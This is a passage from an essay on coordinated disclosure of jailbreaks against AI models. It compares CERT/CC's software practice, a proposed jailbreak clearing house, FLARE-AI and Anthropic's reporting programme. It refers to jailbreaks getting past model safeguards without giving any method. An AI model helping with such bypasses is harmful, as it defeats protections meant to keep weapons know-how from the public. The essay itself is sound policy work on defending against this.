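Google is right that developers need these details, but a separate reporting form could ask for them. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the product's own feedback tools, they could report individual answers but found no way to describe a jailbreak method, which is a more important omission. They also dispute that repairs must take a long time, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic repaired the Amazon bypass in less than three weeks, which supports their view.

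There are stronger reasons to keep reports of attacks confidential than to have no channel for reporting them. A report may contain a working attack, and the evidence that it works may include instructions for a weapon. Bounty participants also learn about a company's classifiers and see its test questions, which could help an attacker. A jailbreak can still be dangerous after a company fixes it if a reworded version works or another company's model is vulnerable.

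These are good reasons to keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but they don't justify hiding that a model was broken. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay, and to tell governments and other affected developers. This compromise would keep most of the security benefit and remove much of the secrecy that mainly protects companies' reputations.

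Too much secrecy can also backfire. Researchers who dislike the terms may publish their jailbreaks on social media, and dishonest ones may sell them. Some companies may prefer not to receive reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this may explain companies' silence, but they have no direct evidence that any company has ignored a report for this reason.

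### The model from software security

Software companies and researchers argued for years about similar problems before settling on coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted reports of software flaws since 1988. It forwards each report to the affected companies and later publishes a notice that credits the finder, unless the finder prefers not to be named.

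CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline of 45 days from the first report for publishing a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if a fix requires changes to a technical standard. It warns companies before publishing and includes their side of any disagreement.

The deadline gives companies time to respond but prevents them from burying a report. CERT/CC rejects keeping quiet until a fix is ready. In its experience, people who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often publish it themselves to force the company to act. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that earlier research found that neither immediate full disclosure nor permanent secrecy is best for society.

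### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. Researchers would pass an identity check and could report all year round. The clearing house would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited delay, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a reward funded by the companies. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

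Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already proposed a similar Disclosure Coordination Center, along with standard reports and protection for responsible researchers. Some of the infrastructure has since been built.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built with advice from 49 experts, lets someone report a flaw to several organisations with one form. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system then shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory, and suggests recipients based on the answers. The reporter decides who receives the report, and the system doesn't keep a central copy.

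One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose specialists can review a report and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But the system was only a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

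Sending reports to more organisations also makes leaks more likely. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak, and 12 receive it, there is an 11% chance that at least one will leak it. A clearing house could reduce this risk by giving the working method only to companies that need to fix something, and a general description to everyone else.

Companies can also improve their own reporting channels without waiting for a clearing house. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same terms for biological and other weapons-related jailbreaks. They think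 Anthropic was more open about hacking because the suspension put it under pressure. Another possible reason is that many outside defenders can use information about hacking, while few can use details of a biological jailbreak.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

People disagree more often about what counts as a jailbreak than about what counts as a software flaw, because companies set different limits on dual-use requests. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, and proposes a process for settling disputes about which reports are valid. The process would work only if developers stated clearly what their models should refuse.

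It is also harder to tell when a jailbreak has been repaired. A software patch can often remove a bug completely, but a new classifier only makes a technique less likely to work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what "patching" would mean for AI and raised the possibility that people should presume AI systems to be vulnerable, in which case private disclosure might be unnecessary. Developers have since shown that private reports can lead to useful repairs, but a disclosure policy for jailbreaks still needs a test for when a repair is good enough, such as whether reworded versions of the attack also fail.

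Publishing the details of a software flaw helps people who run the software, because they can install the patch, look for signs of an attack or switch the program off. The potential victims of a jailbreak usually have no such options, and many have never used the model. They benefit from publication mainly because it puts pressure on the developer and informs customers and regulators. A report on how much the attack costs, how severe it is and how long it takes to fix can do most of that without revealing the method.

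Unlike most software, a hosted model can be repaired for every user at once. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a software patch becomes available before it shares full technical details, which gives people time to install the patch. A hosted model doesn't need this extra time. Its developer may also be able to block a cheap jailbreak within days, so a 45-day deadline could be too long. Anthropic's seven-day limit for software flaws that attackers are already using might be a better starting point, with extensions for weaknesses that require retraining the model.
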